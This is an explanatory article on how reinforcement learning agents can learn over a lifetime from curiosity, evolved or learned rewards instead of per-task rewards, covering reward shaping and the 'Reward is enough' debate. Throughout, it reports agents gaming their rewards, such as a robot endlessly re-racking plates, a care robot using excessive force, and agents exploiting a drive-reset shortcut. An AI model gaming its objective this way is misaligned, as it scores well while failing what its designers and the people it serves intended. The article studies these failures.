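# Reinforcement learning agents that keep learning over a lifetime without a reward written for each task

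## Why avoid writing a reward for every task?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers usually write a new reward rule by hand for each task, such as a point for winning at backgammon or for every metre a walking robot moves forward. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have instead looked for general rewards that would serve many tasks and keep an agent learning for as long as it runs. The candidates include curiosity, control over the environment, goals the agent sets for itself, influence over other agents, and values learned from people. More recently, researchers have also used language models to judge what to reward.

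### How an agent learns from reward

A household robot has to clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher. At each moment, the *state* describes its situation, including where the plates are, where its gripper is, and whether the dishwasher door is open. The robot chooses an *action*, such as moving its arm or closing its gripper. A moment later it is in a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Learning means changing the policy so that the robot collects more reward.

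What counts is reward over the long run. The algorithm maximises the expected *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones weigh less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot would never cross the kitchen to get a plate. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the robot's work never ends.

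The simplest reward for this job is 1 when the last plate is in the rack and 0 at every other moment. This *sparse* reward matches what the owner wants quite well, but an untrained robot moving its arm at random will almost never load a dishwasher, so it keeps receiving 0 and has nothing to learn from. A *dense* reward also gives credit for progress along the way, with a little for moving the gripper towards a plate, more for lifting it, and more again for placing it in the rack. The robot starts learning much sooner, but the designer has to specify several more terms and could make a mistake in any of them.

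### The trouble with one reward per task

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each plate it places in the rack. A robot that racks eight plates, one every ten steps, and then stops earns a return of about 5.3 at the same discount rate. A robot that keeps taking plates out and putting them back at the same pace forever earns about 9.6. The reward therefore favors the second policy, even though that robot may never clear the table. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the specified reward while missing what its designer wanted. The designer can subtract a point for each plate removed, but then the robot works too slowly. The designer adds a penalty for time, and the robot starts to chip plates. The designer then has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one chipped plate.

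Specialists design rewards through this cycle of writing and tuning, called *reward engineering*. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars that used reinforcement learning. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had arrived at their reward. In all eight cases they had followed some version of this cycle, writing a weighted sum of terms, training, looking at the result, and adjusting the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten publications gave a thorough account of its reward, discount rate, stopping conditions and time step.

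Language models can now do much of this writing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which a language model proposes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises it, notes that such rewards typically far surpass those that people write. This weakens the objection that writing rewards is laborious, but does less to answer the objection that it is prone to error. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the initial checks. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Telling the good rewards from the bad required training a policy on each for a million steps.

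Agents could also score highly while behaving badly. In a small study, two of the benchmark's authors watched recordings of the trained policies, including simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two absurd policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. These reached comparable scores, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward, not in the training. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

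A reward that works in every case its designer considered can also fail in a new one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers think of particular training scenarios and check that the reward produces good behaviour in them, but the agent eventually encounters others, such as a new type of terrain. If the designer tested the robot in a house without children, the dishwasher reward has no term for a toddler standing next to the open door.

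A household robot may also face tasks that nobody anticipated, for example when the family gets a dog or a pipe bursts. Designers cannot supply rewards for such tasks in advance, an objection that *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) raises against an earlier framework in which every new task arrives with its own reward. The owner could write a reward when the need arises, but then the tuning and failed attempts would happen in the owner's home.

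Animals seem to handle problems their ancestors never met without having their motivational systems redesigned for each one. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) started from this observation in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that handcrafting a special-purpose motivational system for each problem "should be largely unnecessary".

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The vocabulary for the alternative comes from psychology. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull explained all behaviour by bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through things the animal had learned to associate with relieving them. Some animal behaviour did not fit this theory. In a 1950 study by Harry Harlow, rhesus monkeys worked for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without any explicit reward. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*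 (Barto, 2012) reports that the term "intrinsic motivation" has been attributed to that study. Other experimenters found that hungry rats would, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one.

Most psychologists came to accept that exploration and play are rewarding in their own right. A follower of Hull could answer that exploring became rewarding because it had led to food in the past, but Barto recounts two findings against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. Also, a reward learned by association loses its force unless the animal keeps meeting it together with the original reward, but the opportunity to explore goes on motivating animals without this repeated pairing. Psychologists call behaviour *extrinsically* motivated when it aims at an externally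 supplied reward, such as a prize or a salary, and *intrinsically* motivated when a person or animal does it for its own sake.

For machines, the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards is slightly different. An *extrinsic reward* defines a particular task, as the reward for each plate does. An *intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience, by a rule meant to work across many tasks. For example, a robot could be rewarded for every observation it predicted badly, whether in the kitchen or the garden.

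Barto argues that an animal's body generates both extrinsic and intrinsic reward signals internally, so the body's boundary doesn't separate the two kinds. The "agent" in reinforcement learning corresponds to the part of an animal that learns from reward, not to the whole animal, and the nervous system turns events into reward signals even when the event is a meal. By the same reasoning, a plate counter in the robot's own software still produces an extrinsic reward. The learning algorithm handles both kinds of reward identically, as numbers, so researchers can swap one for the other without building a new algorithm. Barto concedes that the distinction is hard to define formally, and borderline cases exist. A person still has to write the intrinsic rule, but the hope is to write it only once.

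### Three measures of information

Many intrinsic rewards are higher when the agent gains information or has a detectable influence. Their definitions use three quantities from information theory, usually measured in bits.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its next toss is easier to guess.

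*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. Treating that nine-in-ten coin as fair gives an average penalty of about 0.53 bits per toss. The order matters, since treating a fair coin as a nine-in-ten coin gives a penalty of about 0.74 bits.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the robot presses one of four buttons at random and each button lights its own lamp, seeing the lamps gives 2 bits of information about which button it pressed. If there are only two lamps, each wired to two buttons, seeing them gives 1 bit. If the lamps flicker regardless of the buttons, seeing them gives no information.

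### What "lifetime" and "open-ended" mean

Most reinforcement learning experiments divide experience into episodes, such as one game or one run through a maze, and reset the environment after each. A robot that works in one house for ten years gets no resets. Its tasks come in an unplanned order, and something it learned may be useful again months later. *Continual learning* is learning from such an unbroken, changing stream of experience without losing old abilities or the capacity to acquire new ones. The case for intrinsic reward rests largely on this setting. Chentanez and colleagues expected an agent to build up reusable skills when it had no pressing problem to solve, then solve later problems by combining and adjusting those skills instead of starting from individual movements.

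*Open-ended learning* is a stronger and vaguer idea than continual learning. Sigaud and colleagues counted more than 200 machine learning papers that used the term in 2022, and found very few attempts to define it. They distinguish it from David Abel and colleagues' formal account of continual learning, in which a problem is continual if the best agents never settle on a final policy. An agent could meet that condition by switching among a few policies forever, like a robot that relearns the summer routine every June and the winter routine every December, whereas open-ended learning requires something new to appear.

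By their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any point in time, the process will later produce an item that is new to that observer. The items might be goals, behaviours or reward functions. It follows that the number of distinct items has no upper limit.

Whether an agent counts as an open-ended learner depends on the observer, who may be a person or a program that measures novelty. A naive observer would consider a robot open-ended if its goals were to count to 10, then 11, then 12, or to reach speeds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 metres per second as it approached its maximum. Sigaud and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using a more demanding observer or requiring the agent to keep generating new *kinds* of goal, but they acknowledge that the new kinds could be trivial too. Also, no experiment can confirm that novelty will continue forever.

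In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026), Zhu and Van Roy object to novelty as the criterion because an agent can keep producing new policies without acquiring any information that helps it do better. (They describe Sigaud and colleagues' 2023 definition as requiring items to be learnable as well as novel. It requires only novelty, but the objection holds either way.) They propose useful information as the criterion instead, and develop it for *bandits*, simplified problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choices do not affect the situation it faces next.

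Their central quantity is the *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward ρ: the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose actions worth ρ on average. In symbols,

B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ,

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the action and I for mutual information. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the time so far, keeps growing in proportion to that time.

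Most textbook bandits fail the test. With eight possible actions, 3 bits are enough to identify any one of them, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed 3, however long the agent plays. Having infinitely many actions does not help if their values are unrelated, because the average then grows at most logarithmically with time.

Zhu and Van Roy construct one environment that is open-ended, the "insatiable linear bandit". It has infinitely many items, each with a fixed hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent chooses any finite number of items and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. About one item in six has a positive value. Adding unknown items loses reward on average, but each good one the agent identifies raises the reward it can get, and there are always more to find. A variant in which every reward is 0 or 1 is also open-ended,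 so the result does not depend on unbounded rewards.

The newer definition rules out the robot that only counts higher, unless counting higher earns it more reward and requires new knowledge. But the definition can't be applied without a reward, because information is useful only for some purpose, which makes it awkward for an agent that has no task. Sigaud and colleagues' version suits agents that invent their own goals, but it requires an observer whose standards somebody has to choose. Zhu and Van Roy's results also cover only bandits, where actions don't change what the agent faces next, as a household robot's actions do.

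### What "without hand-crafted rewards" can mean

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) write in *Value Internalization* that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards play a key role in building agents that learn in an open-ended way across a lifetime without a hand-crafted reward for each task. They cite work on evolved rewards (Singh et al., 2010), curiosity (Schmidhuber, 2010), control over the environment (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015), goals set within the agent (Kulkarni et al., 2016), and influence over other agents (Jaques et al., 2019). This accurately describes the aim of this research, but it is much less clear whether any of these rewards has achieved it, partly because "without hand-crafted rewards" describes at least three different arrangements.

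The mildest approach keeps the task reward and adds a general bonus. In work by Chentanez and colleagues, an agent explored a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only if the bell rang while the music played in the dark. Making the monkey cry out from scratch took a sequence of fourteen steps. The agent earned a bonus whenever the light or sound changed in a way it could not yet predict, and the bonus shrank as its predictions improved. The algorithm added this bonus to any task reward when it updated the agent's choice of actions. The designers wrote no reward for ringing the bell, but they did decide that changes in light and sound would be the events that could earn a bonus.

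A stricter setup removes the task reward during training. The dishwashing robot might spend a month in the kitchen opening drawers and moving cups, with only an intrinsic reward. The experimenters then introduce a task with a hand-written reward and measure how much faster the robot learns it than a robot without that month. Barto notes that a fair evaluation of such agents needs a collection of tasks, since the goal is broad competence. People still have to write rewards for the test tasks, and the measured benefit of the month depends on which tasks they choose.

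The agent may also learn the reward. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations, a caregiver rewards the agent for reaching a goal, and the agent trains a model to predict that approval. The model then supplies the reward after the caregiver has gone. People provide examples instead of a formula, and the agent may learn the wrong lesson from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a written reward. They treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, infer the likely objective behind it, and have the agent avoid risks in other situations. A dishwashing robot of this type would slow down near the toddler because its reward wasn't designed with toddlers in mind.

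The rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* fit none of these arrangements. A machine writes each one, but only for a single task, so the next task requires another search.

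## Where can a built-in reward come from?

An animal's basic rewards come from evolution. Animals that found eating, exploring and playing rewarding in the right measure left more offspring. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, turned this idea into a search that a computer can run. A designer writes a *fitness function*, which gives a single score to an agent's whole life. The search then looks for the reward function whose learners score highest on average across many environments:

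r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all reward functions r in a set R.

Here h is the whole history of one life in which the agent learns from the reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. E averages over environments, drawn from a distribution the designer also chooses, and over chance events within each life. The agent learns only from r and never observes its fitness. For the household robot, F might count the evenings in ten years on which the family found a clean kitchen, while r might turn out to reward opening cupboards.

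The set R always includes the *fitness-based reward*, which equals each gain in fitness as the agent makes it, such as 1 for each clean evening. The best reward in R therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one. Singh and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether the best reward does better.

### Boxes and worms

One experiment used a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but their locations varied between lives. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the food inside escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box had a 10% chance per step of closing, with new food inside. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

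Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each one assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, and ignored the agent's location. In one version of the experiment, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function for that version gave 0.5 when the agent had just eaten and both boxes were open, and 0.3 when only one was open. It gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 if a box was half-open. Opening a box therefore raised the reward slightly even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward function spent the first 10,000 steps playing with the boxes, so they had already learned the way to them when food appeared.

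The best fitness-based reward gave the same value to every hungry moment, and its agents ate less over their lives than agents with the best reward overall. They mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close, while the other agents went back and forth and ate from both.

The winning reward contains nothing about where the boxes are, because their locations differed from life to life and each agent had to learn them. Singh and colleagues had predicted that the search would capture what all the environments have in common and leave each agent to learn what is particular to its own.

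The other experiment involved a bird on a 3-by-3 grid of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only from the same square. It built a model of its surroundings and planned with it, but the model assumed that the current observation contained everything relevant, so it couldn't represent the fact that the bird had just checked a corridor. The candidate rewards had two terms:

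r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term pays for doing things that the bird hasn't done lately. The search settled on 0.147 for β₁ and 0.989 for β₂, so most of the weight went to exploring.

Over lives of 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate 409 worms on average, birds that moved at random ate 61, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one. The birds rewarded only for eating got stuck because their model kept predicting food where they had found it before.

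### Why the true objective can be a poor reward

An agent could learn the best behaviour from the fitness-based reward alone, given enough time, a suitable algorithm, an unchanging world and a full view of that world. The agents in these experiments lacked at least one of these. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for a learner's limitations. They cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible, but that without this understanding it helps to value food and sex for themselves. So even if a single reward could be enough in principle, as some researchers argue, a limited learner might make little progress with it.

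This also means the best reward depends on the learner as well as the world. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked would probably need a smaller bonus for exploring.

In both experiments, the search produced a single reward function that rewarded eating and something else, either opening boxes or trying neglected actions. Singh and colleagues therefore see extrinsic and intrinsic reward as a continuum. Activities differ in how directly they contribute to fitness, and those we call intrinsically rewarding, such as play, contribute less directly than those such as eating. Even sex is only a predictor of having descendants. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a reward at the most direct end of the continuum. An agent would receive 1 for every living genotype related to its own, scaled by genetic similarity, and would have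 to discover how to help its genes survive. By Singh and colleagues' reasoning, such a reward would suit only agents that live long enough and observe enough to connect their actions with the survival of their relatives.

### From search to learning

Trying reward functions one by one works only if they have a few adjustable numbers. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the search with gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the outcome. Its reward function is a neural network with memory. At every step, the network computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's whole history, including the task rewards received so far.

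Each life starts with a new task and a randomly initialised policy. The agent updates its policy several times using only the intrinsic reward. The algorithm then works out how the reward network's parameters η affected the policy's parameters θ, and how those affected the extrinsic return G over the lifetime. It adjusts η in the direction

∇J(η) = E[G · ∇_θ log π(a|s) · ∇_η θ],

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of the action a in the state s. Reading from right to left, the reward's parameters change the policy's parameters, these change the probability of an action, and G measures how well things went. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to trace back through, so the algorithm traces a limited number and uses another network to estimate the return from the rest of the life.

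Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward for each of several small grid worlds. In one, a hidden goal stayed in the same place throughout an agent's lifetime. The learned reward favored visiting new places until the agent found the goal, then returning to it. Two hand-designed bonuses, one for rarely visited states and one for prediction errors, kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal. In another world, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which weakened the agent's preference for the object that was about to become bad. Because the swaps came at regular intervals, training could produce this behavior without a hand-written rule.

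The objective covered the agent's whole life, which mattered for exploration. In a world with three objects of unknown value, an agent has to try a possibly bad object to find out what it is worth. An objective that covers only the current episode counts such a trial as a failure, while a lifetime objective credits what the agent learns from it.

The learned rewards also worked for agents they hadn't been trained on. New agents could still learn from the old reward when Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down, added diagonal moves, or switched to a different learning algorithm. The reward depended on where the agent ended up, not on which action took it there. Two methods that transfer policies instead of rewards did poorly with the swapped actions. One of them, RL², did better than the learned reward when nothing had changed, because its agents already knew how to move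 around at the start.

This kind of transfer would help a robot that gets a new arm. But the robot would still need a task reward during its life, because the network uses that reward as input to determine what to reward next. The gradient above also requires a learner that adjusts its policy by gradients. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives an update for learned intrinsic rewards that works with any reinforcement learner.

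Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*, split the agent into two parts. One part starts each life untrained and learns the value of actions from extrinsic reward. The other is a network trained over 500,000 lives, which proposes actions based on what the agent has done so far. In most of the experiments, this network receives no rewards as input. The agent gives equal weight to both parts. The learned motivation affects only the agent's choices, so the agent's estimates of extrinsic reward don't include a bonus.

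In a bandit with ten actions and 100 choices per life, this agent earned 87.7 on average. A standard rule that favours less-tried actions earned 72.9, and an agent that made half its choices at random earned 59.9. The reported standard error of the 87.7 is 25.9, which would make these differences unconvincing, but the reported significance tests imply an error below 2. These can't both be right, so it is unclear how reliable the advantage is. When the same action yielded about 10 in every life, the trained network favoured it from the first step, as an animal might with an inborn attraction. When the payoffs changed during a life, results were mixed, and at the highest rate of change the agent that chose at random half the time did better.

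Evolution can also shape how agents treat each other. In a game called Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean the water supply. Cleaning gives no reward, and ordinary learners end up with no apples. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, gave agents small networks that turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward, and evolved these networks. Randomly matched groups did no better than ordinary learners when each agent had its own network, selected for that agent's own return. When all five shared a network selected for the group's total return, they did as well as agents with a hand-written aversion to inequality.

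The evolved preferences differed between games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' gains rewarding. In a game where apples grew back only if agents left some unpicked, the network needed a more complex mixture of preferences, perhaps to discourage others from taking too much. Wang and colleagues argue that designers may not be able to anticipate the right balance for every environment. However, their agents had perfect knowledge of each other's rewards.

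### When a bonus distorts behaviour

An agent that keeps its task reward and receives a bonus on top may end up pursuing the bonus. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of bonus that can't change which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the agent receives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. Suppose the potential is the number of plates in the dishwasher rack and γ is 0.99. A robot that racks a fourth plate earns 0.96, and loses 1.03 if it takes the plate out again on the next step. The discounted total is −0.06, exactly what it would have received for standing still for two steps. So the robot gains nothing by racking the same plate over and over, as it could with the simple reward per plate.

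The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states, so even a badly chosen potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.

Singh and colleagues see this guarantee as a limitation. A potential-based bonus has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of value, which later learning overwrites. It can speed up learning but can't permanently change what the agent does, and the bird needed a permanent change.

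Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain more generally when bonuses help. They treat learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process or BAMDP. Its state includes the agent's physical situation s and its whole history h, so an action can be worthwhile because of what the agent will learn. The value of being in such a state, for an ideal learner, has two parts:

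V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀),

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The term in brackets is the *value of information*, the extra return the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The last term is the *value of opportunity*, which is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Searching an empty part of a maze has value as information, because the agent can then concentrate on the rest. Standing near a known goal has value as opportunity.

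A bonus helps if it leads the agent towards states with more of either value, and misleads it otherwise. A penalty for surprise is useful where unpredictable places are dangerous, but in a safe environment it can keep the agent looking at a wall because the view is easy to predict. A bonus for prediction errors draws the agent to new places, but also to a television showing random noise, which it can never predict and from which it learns nothing useful.

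Lidayan and colleagues then extend the potential from states to histories, so that it can also measure what the agent has learned. They prove that a bonus based on this potential never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this. To extend the guarantee to the policy that an ordinary agent eventually learns, they also require the potential to have an upper limit and never fall. Such a potential must level off, after which the bonus can no longer make a bad policy look much better than a good one.

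They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. A bonus for distance from the valley floor led the agent to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses. Using that distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but didn't help the agent learn. When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't exploit the bonus.

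This guarantee has a drawback for a long-lived agent, because the motive to explore fades if the potential levels off. That is fine for a problem the agent can finish exploring, like a single valley, but the bird had to keep exploring because the worms kept moving. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that takes back all the agent's accumulated bonuses at the last step of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent learned doesn't become worthless when the episode ends. The method also doesn't suit a robot that works for ten years without resets, because there is no last step at which to take the bonuses back.

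Learned rewards may come without any guarantee. For a method that learns how heavily to weight its bonus, the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists no theorem that adding the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Has the hand-crafting only moved?

A sceptic could say that these methods move the hand-crafting elsewhere, since somebody still writes the fitness function, chooses the environments and decides what the reward can depend on. In the boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on whether boxes were open, used their experience with that world to pick the values to test, and set the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. In Cleanup, the result depended on whether fitness was defined as one agent's return or the group's.

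The objection correctly identifies where the designer makes choices, but a fitness function is often easier to write than a reward. It only has to score a lifetime correctly, whereas a reward also has to help the agent learn. For the bird, counting worms was a good measure of success but a useless reward, and the search used that count to find a useful one. A designer can also reuse the resulting reward in any environment similar to those in the search.

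It is harder to say how far this resemblance has to go. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for a set of innate drives in a grid world of keys and doors. Each candidate reward was based on four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door or box. The reward was the resulting fall in a weighted sum of the squared needs. The search tuned twelve numbers that set each need's weight, how much an event relieved it and how fast it returned.

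On a task that was not used in the search, agents with the best reward found by the search succeeded in 46% of episodes, averaged over all of training. Agents with only the task reward succeeded in 0.4%, and agents with a simple novelty bonus in 6%. Agents with a hand-designed reward that specified which key and door mattered succeeded in 77%. On one of the tasks used in the search, where the hand-designed reward did not include such information, agents with the searched reward succeeded in 35% of episodes, compared with 7% for the hand-designed reward.

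Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero. Agents with the searched reward had learned one task in all 20 runs, but with this action available they learned it in only 4, and their average success fell from 83% to 14%. Agents with no drives had averaged 29%. Using the reset once collects almost all the reward the drives can give in an episode, and three of the four needs never return, so picking up the key or opening the door afterwards earns nothing. "A selection environment can only select against failures it contains," Metoyer writes, and recommends including anticipated exploits. This approach has the same problem as hand-written rewards, which may fail in situations their designers didn't think of.

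Searches also require many lifetimes. Sandbrink and colleagues needed 500,000, each 100 choices long. Nobody can run a household robot for ten years that many times, so the search would have to happen in simulation, and the designer would have to include in the simulation whatever matters in the house.

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) removes the fitness function for tasks. Its system maintains a population of reward functions, written as short programs, each with a policy trained on it. The system tests every policy on every reward. A reward survives if its own policy scores higher on it than any other policy in the population and also beats random behaviour. One language model then uses the results to suggest new rewards, and another writes the code for them.

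In simulated bodies, this produced policies that gallop backwards, crawl and jump on the spot. In a card-handling world, the researchers wrote ten tasks before the search began, then trained an agent to solve them by switching among 15 of the evolved policies. After 10,000 episodes, the agent won 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The 10,000 episodes don't include evolving the policies. Without the language model that plans the search, the same system won 53%.

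A reward only has to be learnable and need its own policy to survive, so a reward for some pointless but difficult trick would pass. Much of the judgement about what is worth trying therefore comes from the language models. In the card world, the most capable of three models produced behaviour that was 62% more diverse, by the researchers' measure, than the next best. People still chose the worlds, the information available to the reward programs and the rule for survival. Bolouri and colleagues say that these bounded worlds rule out any claim of unbounded open-ended evolution.

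## Could one fixed reward be enough for everything?

The bird in Singh and colleagues' worm experiment needed a separate reward for exploring because it was a limited learner. A more capable bird might have explored without one, because exploring leads to worms. Satinder Singh also co-wrote the best-known case for this idea, *Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that maximising a single reward, even a simple one, would require most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence if the agent lives in a rich enough world.

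### The case for a single reward

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness. To earn it, the robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, and remember where they are. Understanding conversation helps it predict the next mess, and social skill helps it persuade young children to make less mess. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and bluff other squirrels about the location. Memory and bluffing don't need separate rewards, because a squirrel without those abilities goes hungry.

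Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters surprisingly little. An agent that received a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collected would have to learn about beaches and tides, and might eventually quarry new pebbles or set up a company to collect them. They acknowledge that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by choosing a reward to fit it, such as a reward for each grammatical sentence. But they make the stronger claim that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities without being designed to.

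The argument also gives a reason for an agent to keep learning throughout its life. A person may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, become a hunter or a farmer, or go blind. No agent can store the knowledge needed for every possible life, so it has to learn during its own. If that life is long, the agent also needs rewards along the way, because it can't learn from a reward that comes only at the end.

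The main evidence in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 on every earlier move. Researchers had previously treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them all together and discovered new opening sequences, and the same method worked for chess and shogi. So a single sparse reward can produce many skills. But AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as it needed, each with a clear result, while a household robot has to learn in one kitchen that doesn't reset between attempts.

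Even if the best possible behaviour would be intelligent, an agent might not be able to learn it by trial and error. Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent could, but give no guarantee about how much experience it would need. Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis was so vague that it was almost meaningless, and that it lacked specific evidence. Course slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which seems fair.

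### Is one number enough?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising one reward could produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language, but they object to compressing everything an agent should care about into a single number.

Silver and colleagues wrote that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises don't maximise any weighted sum. Suppose the household robot can work in three ways. One scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 and 10, and the last scores 4 on both. A family might well prefer the last. But with any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 and one of the other options scores at least 5. The designer could instead reward the robot each evening with the lower of its two scores. That is still a single number, but the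 robot would have to track both scores all evening to know what to do next.

Strict priorities are harder to express as a single reward. A family might insist that no amount of cleanliness could justify any risk to a child. With any finite penalty for injury, a cleaner floor will outweigh a small enough risk, so no single number can represent this rule. Few families follow such a rule, though, since having a robot in the kitchen at all carries some risk.

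For an agent with a long life, the strongest of these objections is that priorities change. A robot that receives separate scores for cleanliness, quiet and energy use can learn how to do well on each, even those that hardly matter now. If a baby arrives and quiet suddenly matters, the robot can adapt almost at once. A robot that has only received the total of those scores has much less information to adapt with.

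Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals don't work from a single reward. Evolution selects for reproduction, but it has given animals separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and the value their brains assign to food rises and falls with hunger. This doesn't rule out a single reward, which can depend on how hungry the animal is. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts this and instead emphasises that biological needs often act as minimum requirements, which are harder to turn into a reward.

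A defender of the single reward could answer that a capable agent would develop internal rewards for these needs, as evolution did. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the agent would then have to modify its internal structure, and that building in several objectives from the start is more practical. This is an engineering argument and doesn't show that a single reward must fail. Vamplew and colleagues are also alarmed by the pebble collector, which reminds them of a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

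### Which goals can a reward express?

Richard Sutton, another author of *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. This hypothesis concerns what rewards can represent, whereas Silver and colleagues' claim concerns the abilities an agent would develop by pursuing one. Researchers have since worked out when the reward hypothesis is true.

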